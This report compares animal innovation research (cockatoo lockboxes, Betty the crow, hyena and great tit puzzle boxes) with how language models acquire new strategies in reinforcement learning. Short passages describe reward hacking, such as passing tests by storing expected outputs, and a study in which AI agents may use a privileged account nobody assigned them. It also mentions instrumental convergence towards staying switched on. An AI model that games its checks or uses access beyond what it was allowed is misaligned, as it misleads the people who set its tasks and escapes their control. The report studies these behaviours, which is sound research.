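# When trained agents invent new instrumental strategies: evidence from animal innovation and machine learning

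## Trained agents, instrumental strategies and the comparison with animals

An instrumental strategy is a way of acting that is useful because it helps to reach some further goal. Animals and machine-learning systems both acquire such strategies, mostly by repeating what has worked before. Occasionally one of them reaches its goal in a way that nobody taught it. In animals, biologists call this innovation, meaning a new behaviour, or an old behaviour used in a new situation, that solves a problem. Researchers who train artificial agents see something similar and would like to predict when it will happen.

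*Explorative Learning and Functional Inferences on a Five-Step Means-Means-End Problem* (Auersperg, Kacelnik and von Bayern, 2013) reports an experiment in which cockatoos had to open five locks to reach a piece of cashew nut behind a small window in a wooden box. Each lock jammed the next, so a bird had to pull out a pin, undo a screw, lift a bolt, turn a wheel until it came off its axle and push aside a flat bar, in that order. Pipin, a hand-raised male Goffin's cockatoo, had practised only on the bar, and nobody showed him how to open the other locks. He got the nut in his fifth session, after less than 100 minutes with the full set of locks. He took the screw out with his foot, which no other bird in the experiment did.

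The software case is a small language model that works on strings of letters. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, invented a grammar of legal substitutions, such as replacing *ae* with *c* or *bc* with *a*. The researchers grew a long string from a single letter, and the model had to reduce it back to that letter, writing out every substitution, within 256 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes). On two fifths of the training problems, the step-by-step solution exceeded this limit. The model eventually began to replace *bae* with *a* directly, combining two legal steps into one. The text it first trained on contained no such compound steps, which are known as macros.

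The macros were untaught but hardly surprising, because Abdulsalam and colleagues chose the limit so that hard problems would call for a shorter route. Other solutions surprise the experimenters. In *Adaptation of the Aesop's Fable paradigm for use with raccoons (Procyon lotor)*, Stanton, Davis and colleagues (2017) wanted raccoons to drop objects into water to bring a floating treat within reach. According to Live Science's *Raccoons Ace Cognition Test (But Sometimes They Cheat)*, one animal climbed the heavy tower that held the water and rocked it until it fell over.

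### What training does

An agent is anything, whether a bird or a computer program, that takes in its situation and acts on it. Its policy is the rule, learned in training, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward is a number that scores the outcome. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make better-rewarded actions more probable. Nobody has to show the agent the right action, so the method can find solutions that its users did not have in mind.

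A policy π(y | x) gives the probability of taking action y in situation x. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies this scheme to language models, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. Many methods treat each prompt as a separate problem, so the sum reduces to one reward for one response.

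Language models learn a great deal before reinforcement learning begins. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples, largely from the internet, to produce a base model that has learned enough of the patterns to make sense of new material. Reinforcement learning is part of the post-training that follows. The reward may come from human preferences between answers. In mathematics and programming, developers can instead use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check accepts or rejects each answer.

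The simplest such reward is 1 for an answer that matches the reference and 0 for any other. For a program, a suite of software tests can provide the reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) treats rewards of this kind as reliable and not directly open to manipulation by the policy. This is a fair description of how the checker computes the score, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the task was done, since a program can pass every test by storing the expected outputs and still be useless. Scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task is called reward hacking.

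Abdulsalam and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization, which has the model attempt the same problem several times and scores each attempt relative to the group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or roughly +1.7, and each failure scores roughly −0.6. The algorithm then raises the probability of what the model wrote in the successes and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the failures. Over many rounds, features that are more common in successful attempts become more frequent. The algorithm does not directly change the probability of an action that appears in none of the attempts, however useful that action would have been.

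### Means and goals

Pipin got no food for removing the pin, screw, bolt or wheel from the box. Each step was useful only because it made the next one possible, hence the term "means-means-end" in the title of the cockatoo study. But Auersperg and colleagues add that a bird that perceives a freed lock as progress may find freeing it rewarding, in which case the means has also become a small goal. The rewriting model got no reward for intermediate steps. It received 1 for a properly formatted solution that ended on the right letter and 0 for everything else, so using a macro increased its reward only when the macro helped it reach such a solution.

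A study can record whether an agent reached its goal separately from how it got there. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) does this in a set of staged workplace tasks for AI agents, meaning language models that developers have connected to tools and set to work through many steps. In one task, the agent has to submit a computing job before a deadline. It has its own account and an official way to request priority, but it can also reach a more privileged account that nobody has assigned to it. The study records whether the agent submitted the job and whether it used the privileged account. All four combinations are possible, including an agent that breaks the rule by using that account and still misses the deadline.

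The same tasks come in two versions. The rules allow the shortcut in both, but it helps in only one. Comparing them is a sensible way to check whether a behaviour is instrumental. If the behaviour is just as common when it brings no advantage, its usefulness probably does not explain it, and habit or a misreading of the instructions is a better guess. Even when a behaviour passes this check, an observer learns little about what goes on inside the agent. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues therefore use their label for a type of action and leave its cause open.

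Some means, such as staying switched on, would help with almost any goal. The thesis that capable agents will tend towards them is called instrumental convergence. Most instrumental strategies are much narrower. For example, a macro for one invented grammar is useless outside that grammar.

### Found in training, or worked out on the spot

Gizzi, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents*, imagine a robot in a room of nine squares with a box, an exit and a light switch. The robot has to leave with the lights off, and the lights stay off only while something holds the switch down. It knows how to move and how to push the box onto an empty square, but it needs to push the box onto the switch.

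The agent could reach this solution in two different ways. It might shove the box around, happen to land it on the switch, and be rewarded often enough that its policy comes to favour that push. Or it might work out before moving that a box could hold a switch down, and succeed at the first attempt. An observer who saw only the final push could not tell which had happened.

The line is easier to draw with language models, because training and use are usually separate. Training changes the model's weights, the connection strengths that store what it has learned, and these stay fixed in ordinary use. The macros arose in training, over many rewarded attempts, so when the finished model applies one to a new problem, it is reusing what it learned in training. A finished agent would make a discovery within a task if it ran into an obstacle, reasoned in writing about what else might work, and kept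 trying and reading the error messages until it found a method that no reward had ever strengthened. That discovery is lost when the task ends unless the agent keeps notes or its developers later train on the transcript.

The distinction matters for prediction. When a strategy develops during training, someone who inspects the attempts at intervals can watch it become more common. But a strategy that a finished agent works out on the spot may first appear in the transcript where it takes effect. Training can also contribute to these later strategies by strengthening general habits, such as trying another tool after a failure, that make the agent more likely to find new solutions on the spot.

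In animals, discovery within a task is not clearly separated from learning. Pipin's first success with the fully locked box resembles discovery within a task, because he had never got a nut out of it before. But his brain kept learning while he worked, and five sessions of handling locks gave him plenty to learn from.

### Motivation, exploration and repertoire

Biologists have proposed many causes of innovation. In *Animal and human innovation*, Reader, Morand-Ferron and Flynn list seventeen processes, from curiosity to analogical reasoning, in addition to the social and physical surroundings, and they expect different innovations to have different causes. Many of these causes fall under motivation, exploration or repertoire. Experimenters can study these three, at least to some extent, in both animals and machines, which is harder to do with insight.

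Motivation in animals can be extrinsic, such as wanting food, or intrinsic, such as interest in the task itself. Rössler, Mioduszewska and colleagues (2020) use both terms in *Using an Innovation Arena to compare wild-caught and laboratory Goffin's cockatoos*. Motivation can also vary with the animal's state, such as hunger. Researchers often infer it from behaviour such as how long an animal stays near a task or how often it touches it. These measures are close to persistence, which is how long or how often an individual keeps trying.

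The obvious counterpart to motivation in a trained agent is reward, but in one respect it fits badly. Doubling the reward in the worked case above would still leave each success counting as +1.7, because the algorithm divides by the spread of scores in the group. The difficulty of the task matters more. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed by the old route, the scores do not differ and training does not favour a new route. A new route is more likely to be learned when the old one often fails and another occasionally works. After training the agent receives no reward, and the nearest thing to motivation is then the stakes the user describes and whether the ordinary route is open.

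*Wild raccoons demonstrate flexibility and individuality in innovative problem-solving* (Stanton, Cooley-Ackermann and colleagues, 2024) defines exploratory diversity as the number of different behaviours an individual shows, and distinguishes it from the time the individual spends on the task. A raccoon that scratches at the same door for an hour is persistent but has explored very little. For a language model, the counterpart is the variety of the actions it samples. The model samples each piece of its response from the policy's probabilities, so repeated attempts at one problem differ, sometimes a lot and sometimes only in wording. If a thousand attempts all carry out the same idea, the model has explored very little, like the raccoon.

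Neophobia, the reluctance to approach unfamiliar things, limits exploration in animals. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a loosely similar penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference policy during training. However, this penalty discourages unusual responses rather than contact with unfamiliar surroundings.

Repertoire is the set of skills an individual has before it meets the problem. Pipin brought his practice with the bar, along with the beak, tongue and feet of a parrot. A trained agent brings whatever it learned in pre-training and any previous reinforcement learning. The rewriting model's repertoire is easy to describe because the researchers generated all of its training data. For the leading commercial models, the repertoire is nearly impossible to determine from outside, since developers publish little about how they make them.

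The predictors depend on one another. Exploration depends on repertoire, as Rössler and colleagues observe, because an animal can only try movements it is able to make. A motivated animal also spends longer at the box and so has more chances to try something different. To separate these effects, an experiment has to change one predictor and hold the others constant. This is easier with machines, because a researcher can train two copies of a model that differ only in their pre-training data, or run one model on one problem a thousand times from the same starting point. Animal studies can also inform work on machines. In *Mechanical Problem Solving in Goffin's Cockatoos* (Baum, Rössler and colleagues, 2024), a team of roboticists and biologists analysed the behaviour of cockatoos at a lockbox, partly because such puzzles are still hard for robots.

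### Where the comparison is weak

Reward in training differs from hunger in animals. Hunger is present while an animal acts, and eating relieves it. After a model's attempt, the training algorithm uses the reward, which is a number, to adjust the model's weights. Reward never satiates the model, and the model receives none in ordinary use. A result about hungry birds is therefore little more than a reason to run an experiment on reward or difficulty in a model.

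Failure also has different consequences for animals and models. A wild animal that tries a strange food or lingers over a strange object risks poison, predators and lost time, while a failed attempt in training only slightly changes the model's output probabilities. What counts as an individual differs too. Ten cockatoos have ten histories, but ten runs of one model are more like repeated tests of a single bird that remembers nothing between them. A large number of runs can show what that model tends to do, but not whether another model would do the same.

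The most awkward difference from animals is that a language model has been trained on much of what people have written, including repair manuals, puzzle books and forum posts about getting round software restrictions. A strategy that astonishes the model's designers may have been described online years earlier. Auersperg and colleagues could state that their birds had taken part in only one previous experiment, on an unrelated subject, but nobody can give a comparable assurance about a model trained on much of the internet. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing a grammar that no one had written about, but the model they studied can only rewrite strings.

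## What makes a strategy new, and new for whom

Whether a strategy is new depends on what it is compared with, such as one animal's past behaviour, the habits of its population or everything people have recorded. A chimpanzee that cracks a nut with a stone for the first time does something new for itself, even if others in its population have done so for generations.

### Definitions from animal research

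In 1985 the primatologists Hans Kummer and Jane Goodall defined an innovation as either a solution to a new problem or a new solution to an old one. Huebner and Fichtel (2015), in *Innovation and behavioral flexibility in wild redfronted lemurs (Eulemur rufifrons)*, explain that finding a new solution to an old problem can be harder because the animal first has to stop using one that has worked before. They cite three chimpanzees that kept using a practised technique after experimenters had made it useless. A policy that training has pushed towards one rewarded route faces a similar difficulty.

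Kummer and Goodall's wording doesn't specify for whom a solution must be new. In 2003, the biologists Simon Reader and Kevin Laland specified the population, defining an innovation as "a new or modified learned behaviour not previously found in the population". As Reader and colleagues explain, the word "learned" excludes accidents that don't affect later behaviour. Because the behaviour must be new to the population, only its first occurrence counts. Otherwise, a species whose members readily copy one another would appear to innovate all the time.

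Researchers can identify an innovation by its first appearance only if someone is watching when it happens. *Animal innovation defined and operationalized* (Ramsey, Bastian and van Schaik, 2007) objects that counts made this way depend on the size of the population and on how thoroughly it has been studied. The paper instead defines innovation at the level of the individual animal, as a learned behaviour that is new to that animal and does not simply result from copying others or from a change in the surroundings.

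Ramsey and colleagues illustrate innovation with an imaginary chimpanzee called Eureka, whose group cracks nuts with branches. If Eureka starts using a stone and keeps doing so, she has innovated. It doesn't count as innovation if she picked up the habit from a female in a neighbouring group, or if a forest fire destroyed the branches and nearly every chimpanzee turned to stones. If she uses a stone once and is no more likely to do it again, they call the act an improvisation.

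The forest-fire case shows a problem with applying Ramsey and colleagues' definition to trained agents. Suppose every copy of the string-rewriting model, trained under the same token limit, came to use macros. Under that definition, the macros would be attributed to the environment and would not count as innovations. But a developer wants to foresee predictable shortcuts as much as eccentric ones, so in this report a new solution counts as an innovation even if most agents in the same position would have found it.

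Some researchers define these terms differently. *Not by transmission alone*, a paper on cultural evolution, uses "invention" for the new behaviour and "innovation" for its spread through a group.

### How large is the step?

Under a broad definition, a bird innovates if it feeds in a new patch or if it shapes a stick to pull a worm out of a crevice. In *The magnitude of innovation and its evolution in social animals*, Arbilly and Laland (2017) distinguish such cases by magnitude, or how far a behaviour departs from the population's average.

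In Arbilly and Laland's simulation, each of 100 animals carries a gene with a value between 0 and 1. When an animal innovates, the payoff of its new behaviour is drawn from a normal distribution. The mean is 0, which represents the payoff of the population's usual behaviour, and the standard deviation is the value of the gene. An animal with a value of 0.1 therefore produces behaviours that pay about as well as the usual ones, while an animal with a value of 1 produces some that are much better and some that are much worse. Magnitude is easy to calculate here because it measures payoff, but a completely unfamiliar technique that paid exactly as well as the old one would have a magnitude of zero. Arbilly and Laland accept that the magnitude of a real innovation will probably remain hard to state in absolute terms.

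Ramsey and Meneganzin (2025), in *Multilevel Innovativeness and Cross-Species Comparisons*, prefer the term "depth" and suggest measuring it by the number of steps between the new behaviour and existing ones, or by the information and skill the new behaviour requires. They also point out that novelty depends on how finely an observer describes the behaviour. A cow that eats an unfamiliar species of wiregrass is doing something new if the description names the species, but not if the description is just "eating grass", and every act is new if it is described in enough detail.

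Almost any long response from a language model is a sequence of words that nobody has written before. Researchers studying new strategies therefore have to decide what counts as the same strategy, preferably before they read the attempts.

### Boden's typology

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew a similar distinction for human and machine creativity. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she calls an idea P-creative (psychologically creative) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (historically creative) if nobody has had it before. She thinks P-creativity is what needs explaining, since a person who reinvents something has done the same kind of thinking as the original inventor.

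Boden also requires a creative idea to be valuable, but a trained agent's strategy can be valuable by one standard and not by another. Reward hacking earns the agent reward but may be worthless to the person who set the task.

Margaret Boden distinguishes three ways of reaching new ideas. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas that people had not connected, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds unnoticed possibilities within a set of rules, such as a style of painting or a theory of molecules. Transformational creativity changes the rules. Chemists once assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring structure for benzene. Friedrich von Kekulé dropped that assumption and opened up a new area of chemistry.

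Boden concedes that exploration and transformation have no clear boundary, because even a trivial rule change permits something that was impossible before. A macro, for example, combines two legal substitutions, so it stays within the rules of the grammar, but it breaks a rule if the practice of writing out one substitution at a time counts as one. The typology helps describe what an agent did, but two careful observers could classify the same strategy differently.

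### Betty's hook

The best-known dispute about whether an animal's behavior was new concerns Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow. In *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows*, Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik (2002) were testing whether she and a male would choose a hooked wire over a straight one to lift a small bucket of food out of a vertical pipe. On the fifth trial, the male took the hooked wire away, and Betty bent the straight one into a hook and pulled up the bucket with it.

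The researchers then supplied only straight wire. In ten valid trials, Betty bent the wire and got the food nine times, and the male got it once with a straight wire. Betty usually tried the straight wire for about 15 seconds first. She then wedged one end in sticky tape or held it in her feet, and pulled the other end sideways with her beak.

Betty's history made this remarkable. She had been in the laboratory since her capture as a juvenile in March 2000, and her only known experience of pliable material was an hour with pipe cleaners a year before the experiment. She had used ready-made wire hooks but had never seen anyone bend one. Weir and colleagues added that her method differed from the hook-making that biologists had reported in wild crows and would probably not work on natural materials. The task is also hard for children. According to *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, a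 study of the same problem in cockatoos, children up to the age of five failed it, and most succeeded only at eight.

Later work on wild birds weakened the argument. Klump, Sugasawa and colleagues (2015), in *Hook tool manufacture in New Caledonian crows*, gave wild-caught crows plant material and watched them make tools. Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016), in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, explain what the results mean for Betty. Eighteen crows made 85 hooked stick tools, and ten bent the shafts. Most held the stick underfoot and pulled with the bill, but one wedged it upright in a hole and pulled it sideways, as Betty had done with her wire. Plant stems spring back, so a crow has to flex them well beyond the shape it wants. The same vigorous movement puts a pronounced bend in garden wire. Betty may therefore have used a routine she already had when she was caught.

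Rutz and colleagues still leave open the possibility that Betty understood what the task required. *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools* (Weir and Kacelnik, 2006) reports follow-up tests in which she had to bend or unbend aluminium strips to reach food. She managed both, though Rutz and colleagues note that she developed her techniques over multiple trials. It is also uncertain how much of her species' repertoire Betty shared. Eight of the eighteen wild-caught crows never bent a tool, and some of the species' skills may need to be learned. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* cites captive adults that were proficient with sticks but did not make the species' stepped leaf tools when given the leaves.

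Rutz and colleagues suggest that a task in which a straight wire works would have been a helpful control. A crow that bends the wire anyway is probably following a routine. The staged workplace tasks for AI agents include the same kind of control. For now, Rutz and colleagues consider rooks the more compelling case of spontaneous hook-making because nobody has seen them use foraging tools in the wild. Rooks may, however, bend material when building nests.

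Betty's behaviour stayed the same, but the correction changed what biologists knew about her species, and this affected some aspects of novelty more than others. In *Mapping Out the Landscape*, Brown (2022) proposes scoring an innovation on several dimensions, which Ramsey and Meneganzin list as experience with the material, novelty of the movement, novelty of the problem, spontaneity and robustness. Wire was still unfamiliar to Betty, and she still repeated her success, but the movement no longer looked new. Ramsey and Meneganzin object that the dimensions overlap, since a bird that already bends sticks faces a less novel problem when it needs a hook. They conclude that Betty's innovation was less deep than it first seemed.

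### Accident and inference

Betty might have bent the wire because she worked out that a hook would lift the bucket, or she might have pulled at it in a familiar way and happened to make something useful. Collis, Kinghorn and Buckley (2023), in *Understanding Tool Discovery and Tool Innovation Using Active Inference*, built simulated agents that do one or the other. In tool discovery, an agent finds a useful tool by chance while exploring, then repeats the action in the same situation. In tool innovation, the agent infers what kind of tool the problem needs. This definition of innovation is narrower than the one biologists usually use, which includes lucky finds.

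The agent can enter two rooms, left and right, and a reward lies in one of six rooms around them. A tool in the left room extends the agent's reach vertically, and a tool in the right room extends it horizontally. Picking up both gives the agent a compound tool that can reach the corner rooms. The agent chooses among four-action plans according to how likely each is to bring the reward and how much the agent would learn from it. The researchers let it practise for 40 runs on rewards that needed only one tool, then moved the reward to a corner.

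One version of the agent represented the possible tools as unrelated items. Its experience with the two single tools gave it no information about the compound tool, so it had to explore, and in the northeast corner it took about five steps on average at first. The other version represented every tool by its horizontal and vertical reach. This version had never held the compound tool either, but it assembled the tool at the first opportunity and reached the reward in three steps, the minimum.

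In the northwest corner, the second version did less well because it had never tried the "drop" action empty-handed in the left room, and it kept trying it until there was nothing left to learn. When Collis and colleagues made it ignore the value of information, it solved the problem in the minimum of four steps. The version with unrelated items did not, because it lacked the necessary knowledge. Exploration therefore distracted the agent that could infer the tool, although it was essential for the agent that had to discover it. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the two properties themselves, so the experiment shows what an agent can do with a suitable representation but not how it would acquire one.

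Collis and colleagues could inspect what their agents had learned. Rawlings and Reader caution in *What is innovation?* that it is not simple to establish that an animal's innovation was goal-directed. Immediate success on a new combination of familiar parts is good evidence of inference if the observer knows the animal's history, but nobody knows Betty's history before her capture.

### Four baselines for a trained agent

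A language model may have read about a strategy without being rewarded for it, so a claim that the strategy is new needs a stated baseline. The narrowest baseline is the behaviour that rewards have already strengthened in training. In 1996 the psychologist Duane Rumbaugh and two colleagues used a similar standard for animals when they defined "emergents" as new competencies or patterns of response that the experimenter had "never specifically reinforced". Developers can apply this standard by searching for the strategy in the attempts that were rewarded during training. By this standard, a macro stopped being new once the first rewarded attempts containing it had changed the model.

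The training text is a second baseline. A model that follows instructions from an old forum post resembles Eureka copying her neighbour. If a search finds the strategy in the text, the model could have learned it there, but may not have. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because the text may describe the same idea in other words, in another language or for another purpose.

Researchers can also sample the base model heavily to check whether it already produces the strategy. This is the closest equivalent to watching wild crows make tools. It can reveal both strategies the model has memorized and those it assembles from parts, and it does not require access to the training text. The comparison is fair only if the base model gets the same problem, tools and room to work as the trained model. Otherwise, a strategy may be missing because the base model had no opportunity to use it.

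The broadest baseline is the human record, which corresponds to Boden's H-creativity. Boden mentions a program that designed a three-dimensional silicon chip about 25 years before her article. The design received a patent, which requires that an invention not be obvious to someone skilled in the field. Few strategies get such an examination. The human record also includes more than any model's training text, since developers do not collect every document and much of what people know how to do is never written down.

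A strategy can be new by one baseline but not by another. The macros were new to the rewriting model's training text and, because the grammar was invented, to the human record as well. But combining two steps into one is a very common idea in mathematics. Whether a researcher finds such a macro in a base model's output depends partly on how many attempts they read.

### How many attempts make "never"?

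Suppose that a model uses a certain strategy with probability *p* on each attempt at a problem. It fails to use the strategy with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, all *k* of them lack it with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability of seeing the strategy at least once is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Researchers normally use pass@k to measure the chance that a model gives at least one correct answer in k attempts. The formula works equally well for the chance that a model uses a particular strategy at least once, provided that someone checks how the model reached its answers, since it can also guess correctly.

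If a strategy appears on average once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%. A researcher who stops at 16 will almost always report that the model never uses the strategy. The chance rises to 1 − 0.999^1,024, or about 64%, in 1,024 attempts, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000.

The same calculation also limits how common an unseen strategy could be. If a strategy does not appear in 16 attempts, its probability per attempt could still be as high as 17%, because a strategy that common would be absent from one in 20 such sets. After 1,024 attempts without a sighting, the limit is about 0.3%. Whether a strategy appears depends on both the model and the number of attempts, so reporting that it was "never seen" means little without that number.

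Training can make a rare strategy look like a sudden invention. If reinforcement learning raises the strategy's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5 per attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in 16 attempts rises from 1.6% to 97%. Someone who tests the model with 16 attempts before and after training will probably conclude that the model invented the strategy during training. But even if the probability stayed at 1 in 1,000, a training run with 8,000 attempts at such problems would produce the strategy about eight times on average, and the algorithm can reinforce it each time it succeeds.

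Allowing unlimited attempts would be no better. A language model normally gives every next token at least a tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually produce almost any text within its length limit. "The base model can produce it" is therefore true of nearly everything, unless the sampling settings remove the least likely tokens, which makes some texts impossible. A more informative claim gives the probability, or at least a number of attempts that someone could feasibly run.

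The formula applies to one problem at a time. Suppose a strategy has probability 0 on one problem and 1 in 500 on another, for an average of 1 in 1,000. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the average chance of seeing the strategy is about 44%, but applying the formula to the averaged probability gives 64%. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which they aren't if an agent keeps notes between attempts or an animal remembers earlier ones.

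Field biologists have far fewer observations to work with. Before the experiments on bending, the best close-up observations of wild crows making hooks covered two birds and ten tools, and neither bird bent anything. Eight of the eighteen crows in the later group never bent a tool, so the chance that two picked at random from that group would both be non-benders is (8/18) × (7/17), or about 18%. The chance of seeing no bending would be higher still, because a crow that bends only some of its tools might not do so while being watched.

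## Which animals innovate: field records and puzzle boxes

Innovations are rare, and a biologist may have to watch a species for thousands of hours to recognise one. Louis Lefebvre, a biologist at McGill University, has spent decades collecting other people's sightings instead. Ornithology journals and birdwatchers' newsletters often print short notes about a bird that ate something unusual or got its food in an unfamiliar way. *A global database of feeding innovations in birds* (Lefebvre, 2021) compiles 4,455 of these reports on 1,689 species from 216 publications.

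Raw counts of reported innovations mostly reflect how much people watch each bird species. Researchers therefore adjust each species' total for research effort, measured by the number of articles published about it. Suppose one species has 20 reported innovations and 2,000 articles, and another has 5 innovations and 100 articles. The second has five times as many innovations per article. This adjustment is sensible but rough, because article counts don't directly measure hours of observation or account for how visible a behavior is. More people will see a gull raid a picnic than a warbler do something equally odd in the treetops.

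Species with high corrected rates tend to have large brains and to colonise new areas successfully. McGill University's *Innovative birds are less vulnerable to extinction* describes an analysis of almost all bird species that linked innovation to a lower risk of extinction. These are all correlations across species, so they do not show that a large brain makes a bird innovate. A varied diet, for example, tends to go with both.

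The reports also mix two kinds of behaviour. In a food-type innovation, a bird eats something its species was not known to eat, while in a technical innovation, it gets food in a new way. A bird that eats whatever it comes across will produce many food-type innovations without solving anything difficult.

### Captive tests and wild behaviour

If a puzzle given to captive animals measures the ability behind these reports, the species that do well on it should also be the ones that innovate in the wild. Audet, Couture and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild*, using 203 birds from 15 species of passerines, the order that includes about half of all bird species. They caught 13 of the species in the wild, and the other two were canaries and zebra finches.

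Each bird worked on four puzzles in which an obstacle blocked the food. One required pulling, one flipping, one piercing and one dragging. The birds also took three tests that psychologists often use to measure flexible behaviour. In the first, they learned which of two colours marked the food. In the second, a day later, the researchers switched the colours, so the birds had to reverse what they had learned. The third measured self-control. Food lay inside a transparent cylinder, and a bird had to go round to the open end without pecking at the wall in front of it.

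Species with more technical innovations in the wild needed fewer trials to solve the puzzles. So did species with larger brains, whether or not the researchers corrected for body size. Performance on the colour tests and the self-control test did not correlate with wild innovation or brain size. Persistence may partly explain the difference, because it helps a bird get past an obstacle but leads it to keep choosing the old colour after the rewarded colour changes.

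As they had expected, Audet and colleagues found no significant link between solving puzzles and food-type innovation. They did find one for technical innovation, but the two links could be equally strong, because the 95% intervals overlap considerably. On the study's scale, where a negative number means faster solving, the estimate is −0.20 for technical innovation (95% interval −0.36 to −0.05) and −0.05 for food-type innovation (−0.22 to 0.13).

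The effective sample size for this kind of comparison is 15 species, not 203 birds. The result is still the best evidence that performance on puzzles is related to innovation outside the laboratory. It doesn't explain why some great tits solve a puzzle and others don't.

### Boxes with several openings

An animal solves a new problem the first time it opens a new kind of door, but after that it is using what it learned. To see an animal innovate repeatedly, researchers therefore use a multi-access box, which has several openings that need different movements. Once the animal has mastered one opening, they lock that opening and leave the others working. Stanton and colleagues explain that researchers usually measure repeated innovation by the number of openings the animal finds, and treat time spent on locked openings as a sign of inflexibility.

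Stanton and colleagues could not follow this procedure with wild raccoons. They used a box with 24 doors and four kinds of latch, and recorded which kinds each raccoon opened and in what order. The standard design works with much smaller animals. *The effects of social and foraging experiences across cognitive domains* describes a wooden box 6.5 cm long from which paper wasps could escape by pushing, pulling or sliding a door in the ceiling. After a wasp had left by one door three times, the researchers taped that door shut.

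Many animals given a puzzle box never open it. *A problem with problem solving* (van Horik and Madden, 2016) lists success rates of 10% among 135 meerkats and 14% among 236 great tits and blue tits. These low rates are consistent with innovation being rare, but they also mean that a description of "the innovators" may be based on few animals.

### Hungry and well-fed great tits

Most puzzle-box studies only measure an animal's motivation, but Cooke, Davidson and colleagues (2021) changed it experimentally in *Motivation, accuracy and positive feedback through experience explain innovative problem solving*. They randomly assigned 36 captive great tits to two groups, and 35 took part. Birds in one group had no food for an hour before each trial. Birds in the other could eat until the trial began and also received three wax moth larvae half an hour beforehand, which they always ate.

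The box was a transparent cylinder with a larva on a platform inside. A bird could get food by pulling a lever that made the platform drop, by pushing a door sideways, or by pulling a string attached to a second larva. Each trial lasted up to 30 minutes. When a bird had used the same opening in three trials, the researchers fixed it shut but left it in view. Testing ended once a bird had mastered all three openings or had failed in three consecutive trials.

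Twelve birds solved none of the three openings, 12 solved one, four solved two and seven solved all three. All 23 successful birds used the lever, and for 12 of them it was the only solution they found. But before the main experiment, Cooke and colleagues had offered the birds an opaque tube with a lever, and 19 of them had pulled it to get food. For those birds, using the lever on the cylinder was closer to repeating an old behaviour in a new place than to discovering a new one.

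According to the study's statistical models, well-fed birds took about three times as long as hungry birds to touch the box. The odds that a hungry bird would solve an opening in a given trial were about six times those of a well-fed bird, and hungry birds solved nearly three times as many different openings. The two groups were about equally accurate, which Cooke and colleagues measured as the share of a bird's touches that landed on a working part of the box.

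Accurate birds and birds with relevant experience were more likely to succeed. The total number of touches made no clear difference. Aim may matter more than effort, but total touches are an imperfect measure of effort because a bird that solves the box quickly has less reason to keep touching it.

Part of the effect of experience is ordinary practice at one solution, because a bird counted as experienced in any trial where it could use an opening it had already solved, including a lever it knew only from the opaque tube. Cooke and colleagues did not test whether experience or accuracy affected the number of different openings a bird solved, because both varied from trial to trial. That number is their closest measure of innovation, and of the factors they did test against it, only hunger mattered.

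The birds came from lines bred over generations for fast or slow exploration of new rooms and objects. The two lines did not differ in how soon they touched the box, how often they succeeded or how many openings they solved. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with a personality score would be, because breeding had already made the lines differ in exploration. However, the selected trait combined reactions to objects with reactions to places, so a more specific trait might still matter. Some of the birds also took a self-control test, and their scores did not predict success either.

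Cooke and colleagues also asked whether some birds were consistently better than others. They calculated repeatability, the share of the variation in performance that comes from lasting differences between individuals. Repeatability for solving was 0.31 before adjustment, but it fell to 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, after they accounted for hunger, accuracy and experience.

Hunger had inflated the first figure because each bird stayed in one group throughout, so a bird that was hungry in every trial looked talented. Experience also contributed, because a bird that solved an opening early, perhaps by luck, was more accurate afterwards and so more likely to solve it again. Small early differences could grow into what looked like a lasting difference in ability.

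Accuracy was still repeatable, at 0.45 after adjustment, so some birds consistently aimed better than others for reasons the study did not identify. Johnson-Ulrich, Holekamp and Hambrick (2020) tested wild hyenas with a multi-access box in *Innovative problem-solving in wild hyenas is reliable across time and contexts* and also found stable differences between individuals. The great tit experiment raises the question of whether the better solvers in any such comparison were simply hungrier.

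### Persistence and variety

Benson-Amram and Holekamp (2012, *Innovative problem solving by wild spotted hyenas*) offered hyenas in Kenya's Masai Mara reserve a steel box with about 2 kg of raw meat inside. The hyenas could see and smell the meat but had to slide a bolt sideways to reach it. Only 9 of 62 ever succeeded, although some had as many as 30 trials.

Benson-Amram and Holekamp scored each hyena's exploratory diversity from 0 to 5, with one point each for biting, digging, flipping the box, investigating it, and pushing or pulling it. Hyenas that used more of these behaviors in their first trial were more likely to open the box then or later. Hyenas that worked longer in that trial also tended to be more successful, but not to a statistically significant degree. The researchers entered working time into the model first, so time spent at the box does not by itself explain the result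 for diversity.

Young hyenas approached the puzzle box sooner than adults, worked at it longer and explored it in more ways, but they were no more successful. If these traits were all that mattered, the juveniles should have done better. Adults may have made up for their narrower exploration with strength or experience, neither of which the study controlled for.

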